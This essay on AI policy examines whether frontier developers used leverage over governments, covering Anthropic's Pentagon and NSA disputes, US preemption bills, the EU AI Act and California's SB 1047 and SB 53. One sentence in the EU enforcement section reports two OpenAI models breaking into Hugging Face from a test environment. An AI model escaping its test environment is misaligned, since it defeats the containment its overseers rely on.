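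On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or a bad motive. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. It cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court, so the law on penalties for refusing may stay unsettled for years.

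### Use limits won, favors not found

The four questions for judging an episode have different answers for the Pentagon and the NSA. The Pentagon needed Claude for some months but had a substitute it was willing to use. The NSA seems to have needed Anthropic's model in the spring, since it kept using the model after the head of its department excluded the company.

Anthropic would not provide Claude for military work without two limits on how the military used it. Those limits were conditions on the service itself. Linkage would mean asking for something unrelated, such as a tax break, an export rule or a change to a safety bill. The California ruling's account of three months of emails describes arguments over the two limits, draft wording and offers of help with the transition, but no request of any other kind. The government did not accuse Anthropic of making one, though it had every reason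 to embarrass the company.

Hegseth made the clearest use of linkage in the dispute. To get one clause into one department's contracts, he threatened Anthropic's business with every other agency and with private companies. The president then carried out much of the threat. A government can bring far more unrelated matters into a negotiation than a company can, although people who worry about linkage in AI policy usually have the company in mind.

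Less is known about the spring, because the White House talks were private. Amodei and Wiles discussed Anthropic's "wider plans" as well as Mythos. The company was lobbying on export controls and safety standards in the same months, and later circulated its own draft of a federal AI law. It also hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm that has close ties to Trump and once employed Wiles. Critics can fairly ask whether Anthropic got a friendlier hearing on these other subjects because the NSA needed the company.

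Companies with nothing the government needs also hire well-connected lobbyists, so Anthropic's hiring of Ballard is not evidence that being hard to replace protected it. If anything, the hiring makes the episode harder to interpret. The White House may have softened because the NSA needed Mythos, because Anthropic had found people whom Wiles trusted, or because officials wanted to end an embarrassing fight. No public document shows Anthropic offering Mythos in return for a policy, or threatening to withhold it if it did not get one. Its free help with securing software could have earned goodwill that it hoped to use later, but so could almost any gift to a customer.

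Anthropic's gains were considerable but narrow. In February it lost the Pentagon's business. By May it reportedly had a draft contract with the NSA on close to its own terms, which is a favor in the broad sense that any valuable government contract is. The White House's plan to let other agencies bypass the designation would have been worth a lot of money to Anthropic, but it would mainly have restored what the government had taken away. The June decision on export policy, the area where an administration can do a company a favor fastest, went against Anthropic.

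It is less certain that Anthropic needed leverage to get the NSA's terms. OpenAI obtained its own wording on domestic surveillance in March, after protests by employees and users, even though it had only just replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon and the government could have done without it. But OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard, while the NSA's draft reportedly left out the equivalent clause. The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over that clause in February, so its omission from the NSA's draft is the best evidence that the lack of a substitute made a difference.

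The White House wants to use the contract as a template for other developers. If they get the same terms, the limits will protect Americans whichever model the NSA uses, and Anthropic will have no advantage over competitors that risked nothing to secure those limits. A company interested only in favors would have preferred terms that its rivals could not get.

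## What companies offered and won on federal preemption

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued over the terms of its own service, and the court record contains no request for anything else. A year earlier, OpenAI had made a written proposal that was closer to a trade, in which the government would get access to AI companies' models and knowledge, and the companies would get relief from state AI laws through federal preemption. Lawmakers have since tried several times to pass some form of preemption, but by early December 2026 Congress had enacted none.

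### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI (2025) proposed an exchange in its March 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI strategy. The government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", and the private sector would get "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" that state legislators had introduced that year.

Joining would be voluntary. The Commerce Department would run a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps by remaking its testing body, the US AI Safety Institute. Federal agencies could test models on their own secure premises, learn what the models could do for national security, and coordinate technical standards for safeguarding them. Participating companies would get classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese espionage, protection for the information they shared, and "glide paths" to government contracts, including national security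 work. They would also get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed six months earlier.

Preemption on those terms would have covered far fewer than 781 laws, because that figure counts AI bills on every subject, and most such bills never pass. In *AI Federalism*, an essay on how Washington and the states have divided power over new technologies, Bullock (2025) expects that the vast majority of the bills that do pass will not meaningfully burden AI developers. OpenAI also argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones, so strict state laws would help China.

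OpenAI's proposal offered cooperation on testing in exchange for relief from state laws, which resembles linkage, but OpenAI did not say it would withhold anything if Congress refused. It had already agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute examine its major new models before release, and a government has little reason to make concessions for what a company already gives it. The offer also didn't depend on OpenAI being hard to replace, because any American developer could have joined. It did address the free-riding that Stigler noticed, because a rival that didn't let federal testers examine its models would have stayed subject to the state laws.

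In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that preemption would require an act of Congress. The Commerce Department would therefore have received the access, while Congress would have had to grant the preemption, and the states would have lost authority without having a say in the deal. The executive branch could award contracts on its own, and within months the Defense Department awarded them to OpenAI and three other developers without any such framework. One of the four was Anthropic, whose chief executive had just publicly opposed the preemption measure then before Congress.

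### Three attempts in 2025

That measure went further than OpenAI's request. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI, without replacing those laws with a federal rule. It was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority.

Bullock recounts that supporters in the Senate tried to make the provision more acceptable by renaming it a "temporary pause", exempting laws that do not single out AI, cutting it from ten years to five, and making it a condition of new federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to keep it, voted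 to remove it once he had lost.

Bullock calls the moratorium unprecedented because it would have overridden so much state law without replacing it. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it stopped states from regulating fares, routes and services, but still let them license pilots, zone the land around airports and hold airlines liable for damaged luggage. He accepts that states might overregulate AI and that bad early rules can be hard to undo. But he thinks nobody can decide ten years ahead which level of government should handle which problem, just as nobody could have for electricity when it was new.

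Not all developers wanted the moratorium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed, as Weinberg recalls in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption, but mainly of state rules on frontier models. The House offered much broader preemption and required no testing, access or information in return, so Congress was presumably not offering it in exchange for OpenAI's cooperation.

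The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same July, endorsed a more limited version of preemption (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act at such short notice that no text was public when Bullock wrote on November 24. He expected the attempt to fail, and the act became law in December without the provision.

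President Trump turned to an executive order, announcing on social media on December 8 that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) pointed out the same day that OpenAI's footnote undercut the idea, and predicted that challengers would cite the footnote in court. OpenAI's view of the Constitution does not bind judges, but the footnote shows that the company knew the White House could not preempt state laws by itself.

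Trump signed the order on December 11. It threatened states' broadband grants and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Senate had rejected a similar broadband condition five months earlier.

### Preemption with federal rules attached

After these defeats, supporters of preemption had to offer something in return. Outside the budget process, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so supporters needed about seven Democrats. Bullock thought a moratorium could win them over only if it came with substantial federal AI policy. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws but leave some others in place, such as those that protect children. It proposed no new agency to regulate AI in the states' place.

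On June 2 Trump signed an order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews would give the government much of the access OpenAI had offered in 2025, but developers still did not have preemption.

Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the state laws the draft would override for three years include a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Trahan's office said that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. It also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the bill does not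 distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

A company that wanted preemption to avoid oversight would have gained little, because developers would have taken on real obligations in exchange. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company might escape oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

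Three Democrats and three Republicans released the draft together, but other House Democrats opposed it within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the bill would turn a floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Earlier that week, his group had started running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it would override more protection than it created.

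Weinberg objected even to a three-year freeze. He argues that states passing their own laws will address problems that a single regulator would miss, so Congress should set minimum rules for dangers such as threats to national security and let states go further. Trahan's office believed the federal government could apply transparency and audit standards better than the states. Both could be right, since Congress can set a federal minimum without forbidding stricter state rules. In this draft, preemption was mainly a concession from supporters of federal rules to those who wanted fewer state rules.

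In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft. It would still override state laws on frontier AI but explicitly spare others, including those on child safety, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill that would create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Stan reports that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, and that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By mid-September the negotiators had not published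 a text.

### Anthropic's public proposal and its leaked bill

Anthropic's public position on preemption was stricter than that of OpenAI or Google. It had supported frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 it told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Amodei also called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), which went further than the voluntary reviews Trump had just ordered.

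Amodei set out his reasons in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which regulators test and can ground. He wrote that transparency laws had been the right approach while the dangers were unclear, but that models such as Mythos had made the dangers clear enough to justify binding rules.

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the company's June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill was weaker in several respects than what Amodei had described.

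| | Amodei's June essay | Leaked draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| When the government can block a model | When it presents "unacceptable risks" | When it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
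| How it blocks one | A government power, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Dangers that can justify blocking | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | The first three |

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone.

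Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But Bullock expected that without licensing or minimum standards, evaluators would compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Companies normally pay their own financial auditors too, but those auditors need licenses and have to follow common standards. The FRONTIER Act would also set standards for AI evaluators.

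The draft took its thresholds for blocking a model from California law, where they determine which dangers a developer has to plan for and report. But under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to show a court that such a disaster was imminent, probably before anything had gone wrong. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available, Hashim reports.

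Under the Senate negotiators' plan, the government could block a release and the company could then sue, so the model would presumably stay off the market during the case, whereas under Anthropic's plan it would stay available until the government won. A few months' delay could cost a company a great deal, whichever side won, if its newest model earns most while it is ahead of its rivals.

Stanciuc reports that the draft also barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Anthropic obviously had reason to want such a clause after the Pentagon excluded it and the government imposed export controls in June. Hashim thinks the bill was plainly written by a company protecting itself from a capricious administration. That explanation is plausible, though Amodei's essay had asked for protection against political favoritism before the export order. Anthropic also said the bill would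 leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so it might not prevent a repeat of the June controls.

Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on companies' security and on models that escape containment. His more serious complaint is that only Congress could strengthen the system, because the draft would override many state laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own warning that AI moves much faster than legislation.

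Within three days of the leak, Anthropic promised changes. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that any preemption of safety laws should be narrow and come with a very strong federal standard, and that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. He also said that the power to block models needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did.

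Cimino also explained why Anthropic would propose to override state laws it had helped to pass. He wrote that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not constrain either state or federal regulation. By his account, Anthropic was offering legislators preemption to win votes for a federal law, more than asking them for it. But a company that would benefit from preemption has an incentive to describe it as a concession to someone else.

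Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He thought that a company circulates a bill to show what it wants, so a weak draft suggests that Anthropic would settle for something weaker still. Cimino had compared the blocking procedure to urgent action against workplace hazards, but Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law an official can get a temporary court order without notifying the company, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He would let the government stop a model first and argue about it afterward, though he conceded that officials could abuse the power or the threat of it. After the events of 2026, it is easy to defend Anthropic's wish to involve a judge, but not the one-sided list of harms.

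The leak fits Culpepper's finding that business does best when few people are watching. The draft's most important provisions concerned burdens of proof and evaluators' credentials, which rarely attract attention. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill. Within days of the leak, the company offered to rewrite parts of the draft. Nobody knows how much of the original draft Congress would have accepted.

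### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would vote on preemption. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It backs candidates of both parties who prefer a single national AI policy to separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier safety law and was running for Congress. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI's policy is.

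Anthropic funded a leading opponent of preemption. In February 2026, the month it refused the Pentagon's terms, it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger protections than the states have. Carson, the critic of Trahan's draft, leads the group with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Some months after the gift, Anthropic's own draft bill proposed a version of preemption.

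According to the Campaign Legal Center, these two groups and others raised more than $180 million from AI companies and their backers before the midterms. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The result does not show which group got more for its money, because both supported candidates of both parties. But it did not make Congress more willing to grant preemption on the 2025 terms, since the new majority includes many members who opposed even a three-year freeze with audits attached.

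The industry's limited progress toward preemption by the end of 2026 suggests that campaign money alone could not buy it. The spending gave legislators a reason to fear a well-funded opponent, but with Anthropic's money on the other side, they had that reason whichever position they took.

### Why the president's support did not produce a law

Trump repeatedly said he wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and his party controlled both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026. Preemption still failed, mainly because he could not get the necessary votes without accepting federal rules he didn't want. Overcoming a filibuster required seven Democratic senators, and a bill strict enough to attract them risked losing Republicans and the president's signature. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and the president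 as still opposed to regulation.

The budget process would have avoided the filibuster, but the moratorium's defeat in 2025 showed that Republican senators would not reliably vote for preemption either. Many came from states with their own AI laws, and some did not want to take away states' power to protect children from technology companies. If preemption had been attached to the defense act, opponents could not have voted against it without also voting against military funding, but this gave them an equally strong reason to keep it out of the bill from the start.

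Disagreement between the developers added to the difficulty, because OpenAI had asked for voluntary testing and Anthropic for mandatory testing, and legislators could not satisfy both with one bill. Public concern about AI had also grown by the fall of 2026. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development, but unlikely to do so quickly. Their greater willingness makes a federal law more likely, but it means companies would have to concede more to get preemption.

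As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general or the frontier safety laws in particular. The Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate plan remain proposals. The presidential orders can arrange voluntary testing, send government lawyers to court and put pressure on states that want federal grants, but they cannot repeal a state law. Democrats will control the agenda from January 2027 and might offer preemption in exchange for rules on developers. Preemption would then be part of a deal between the parties and only incidentally a favor to the companies. A preemption bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

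### Whether leverage explains any of this

None of the companies was indispensable in a way that could have moved Congress. OpenAI, which made the most explicit offer, was one of four developers with similar Defense Department awards in 2025. The NSA apparently came to depend on a single developer, Anthropic, in the spring of 2026, but Anthropic was publicly asking Congress not to weaken state laws without a strong replacement. Preemption was also up to Congress, not the NSA.

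OpenAI linked access to regulatory relief in writing but never enforced that condition. It kept working with the government after each attempt at preemption failed, and it signed its Pentagon deal in February 2026 although no federal preemption law was close to passing. OpenAI could have made the administration's help with preemption a condition of replacing Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that it did. Anthropic's draft bill did not make any of the company's government work depend on the outcome.

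The companies got much less than they asked for. The December 2025 order gave them federal support in court and put some pressure on the states. They also got voluntary reviews instead of mandatory ones, although OpenAI itself had offered the voluntary reviews. Given the policy it had announced in January 2025, the administration would probably have done most of this without pressure from developers. Andreessen Horowitz also wanted preemption, and it had no frontier model to withhold from agencies if it didn't get it.

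The terms on offer also got worse for the companies over time, contrary to what a theory based on leverage would predict. In May 2025 the House was ready to override nearly all state AI laws for ten years and ask nothing of developers in return. By June 2026, when agencies depended far more on frontier models, the leading House draft covered only state laws on AI development, lasted three years, and included audits and daily fines. Greater dependence on the companies may have prevented something harsher, but it did not bring them better terms. The models' growing power probably hurt the companies here, because the abilities that made agencies want a model like Mythos also gave legislators a reason to regulate it.

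## Safety rules in Europe and the US states, and threats to leave

A developer can hardly threaten to leave the United States, but it can warn a single state or the European Union that it will take its products, offices or investment elsewhere. This can give it leverage over governments that want the services, jobs and taxes, even if none of their officials use its models.

Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 a year in some market, and a new safety rule would cost it 20 a year. Leaving would forfeit the remaining 80, so officials have little reason to believe it will go. A threat to withhold one product is more believable. If a new feature would earn 5 in that market but cost 8 to bring into line with the rule, the developer would lose 3 by launching it there. A company that moved its headquarters to avoid a safety rule would usually pay for the move and still have to comply, because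 most such rules apply wherever a company does business. Even so, a governor who counts on the company's payroll and taxes may worry that it will move.

### Altman's warning in 2023

On May 24, 2023, while the European Parliament was preparing its version of the AI Act, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that he objected mainly to the draft's "high risk" category, which might have included ChatGPT and GPT-4 and subjected them to extra safety requirements. Altman presented leaving as something OpenAI might be forced to do, citing "technical limits to what's possible". He also told Reuters that the draft was overregulation, "but we have heard it's going to get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to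 quit Europe over regulation*.

The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, and several lawmakers criticized Altman. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said lawmakers would not let American companies "blackmail" them, as The Decoder (2023) reported. Two days after his first remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to BusinessLive's *OpenAI to stay in Europe, says CEO* (2023). The Decoder described it as obvious that OpenAI had never meant to leave the European market to Google.

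OpenAI had just withdrawn from one European country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after making concessions to the regulator by adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

Altman's warning also came too late to explain the main text that the full Parliament adopted on June 14. Two committees had already approved that text, with its separate rules for large general-purpose models, on May 11.

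### What OpenAI asked for in writing

OpenAI had more success with requests it made quietly. In September 2022 it sent the European Commission and the Council a seven-page paper on the draft Act. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The Act adopted in 2024 met most of OpenAI's requests in the paper at least in part.

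| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default | Gives general-purpose models their own duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful |
| Drop an amendment that made realistic generated text and images high risk | Requires labels on such content instead, as OpenAI had suggested |
| Let developers update systems quickly for safety without a long official assessment | Requires no prior assessment for general-purpose models; a high-risk system needs a new one after a substantial change |
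| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, but their providers must document and register them |

After reading the paper and Parliament's 2023 text, Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said OpenAI "got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, agreed that the exemption for minor uses "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". He summed up the company's position as "trust us to self-regulate", because it boasted of its safety measures but did not want the law to make them a minimum standard.

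OpenAI probably did not need leverage to get these changes. It sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT, when few European officials or voters would have missed its products if it had withdrawn them. Microsoft and Google had already asked for much the same thing, arguing that the burden should fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk task. At their first meeting in Brussels, in June 2022, OpenAI's staff did not say what rules they wanted, according to a Commission official. The paper contained technical arguments about definitions, which get little public attention, and Culpepper expects business to do well on issues of that kind.

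OpenAI also did not escape regulation. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The final Act requires their developers to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the separate category for systemic-risk models.

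### France's defense of Mistral

The most serious challenge to those duties came from governments. Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023, was Europe's best hope for a frontier developer. One of its advisers, Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and owned shares in Mistral, warned that the rules under discussion could kill the company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the EU should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models.

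In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. In the Council, a group of at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law. The three have almost half the population, so they needed only one more country to block one.

They still lost on the main point, because the agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties and fines. But it exempted most open-source models from the documentation requirements and reserved the strictest duties for models above the computing threshold, which few had then reached. Both changes suited Mistral, which released some of its models openly. President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it would no longer produce or invent, but France accepted the Act in February 2024.

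Mistral had influence because France wanted a domestic supplier so that it would depend less on American ones, and feared that strict rules would stop Mistral from becoming one. Mistral had barely begun to sell its models, so its influence did not come from a government's dependence on them. Like the technology companies in Ireland that Culpepper cites, it had a government to bargain for it. Larger companies could also benefit from that bargaining. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in it. Van Sparrentak complained that the talk of European champions seemed to have been a front for American companies. The partnership doesn't prove that, but it shows how hard it is to limit a favor to a national champion.

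### Meta and the code of practice

The Act leaves many details of developers' duties to a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signers could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

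Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also argued that the code went well beyond the AI Act. The Commission's list of 21 full signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*), so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

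Meta's refusal gave it little leverage, because the Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code. The Commission could go ahead without Meta once most of its rivals had accepted the code. Meta did not threaten to leave, and there is no evidence that the Commission weakened the code to win it over.

A year earlier Meta had actually withheld products. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, saying the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its license for those models then excluded companies based there. The dispute was mainly about how data protection law applied to training on Europeans' posts, not about the AI Act. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) describes a study that also linked late launches to data protection rules. Late launches alone are poor evidence of pressure,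 because a company may only be waiting until it knows how to comply. Meta went further by publicly blaming the regulators, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed making it easier to train AI on personal data, though many European companies wanted that too.

The American government backed the companies. It accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign the code, Bertuzzi reported. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A government's threat to impose tariffs on a whole economy is more believable than a company's threat to abandon millions of customers.

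### What the EU delayed and what it enforces

In the summer of 2025, Mistral and other European companies also asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, and the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported that 40 large businesses backed a "Stop the Clock" petition, which Kaplan cited to support his position.

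In November the Commission partly gave way and proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens CVs, grades exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Parliament approved the resulting law, the AI Omnibus, in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The law took effect on July 27.

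According to the law firm Cooley, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. Most of the high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own safety rules. But the legislators rejected the Commission's plan to stop registering systems that rely on the exemption for minor uses, the exemption Leufer had credited to OpenAI's wishes. After a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, they also banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

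The delay mostly helped companies that make or use AI for hiring, lending, teaching and industry. Frontier developers benefit if they sell such products, but the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. If American developers had used threats to shape the law, they would probably have attacked those duties.

There are good explanations for the law that don't involve leverage. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. In a statement carried in *Artificial Intelligence*, on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Council traces the law to a request that heads of government made in October 2024, after two reports on Europe's weak competitiveness. The EU has since proposed similar packages for farming, chemicals, cars and defense, where AI developers could not have made any threats.

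Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

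The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, had found the office very cooperative before then. Some lawmakers want it to be tougher. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

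In 2023 Altman warned that OpenAI might leave Europe. The new powers change the bargaining over market access because the Commission can now order a model off the market, so the developer has to worry about being forced to give up its European customers.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has the most to lose if developers move, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to keep the ability to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors every year.

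Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support California's SB 1047 if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to penalize companies that caused harm rather than prescribe precautions, and it opposed a new state agency for frontier models. In August legislators dropped the agency from the bill and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

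Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate the risks and warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty. This was close to an exit threat, but in the letter OpenAI warned that others would leave, not that it would.

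Amodei dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theater and negotiating leverage, since SB 1047 would have applied to any company that did business in California. Elon Musk announced in July that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas because of an unrelated California law, but in August he supported the bill, which would have covered xAI.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and might miss smaller models put to dangerous uses. But he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who starts from that fact may defer to business in the way Lindblom described, even if no company threatens to leave.

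After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. The new law requires safety plans but does not make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. Its lighter duties match both what the experts recommended and what companies wanted.

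Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 included only a small part of this request, letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. OpenAI's proposal would have favored companies that had signed the code over Meta, which had refused to sign it a few weeks earlier.

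### New York's compromise

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version, like SB 1047, forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics predicted that companies would keep their best models out of New York. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that companies had no economic reason to do so, because the bill's burdens were light and New York has the third-largest economy of any state.

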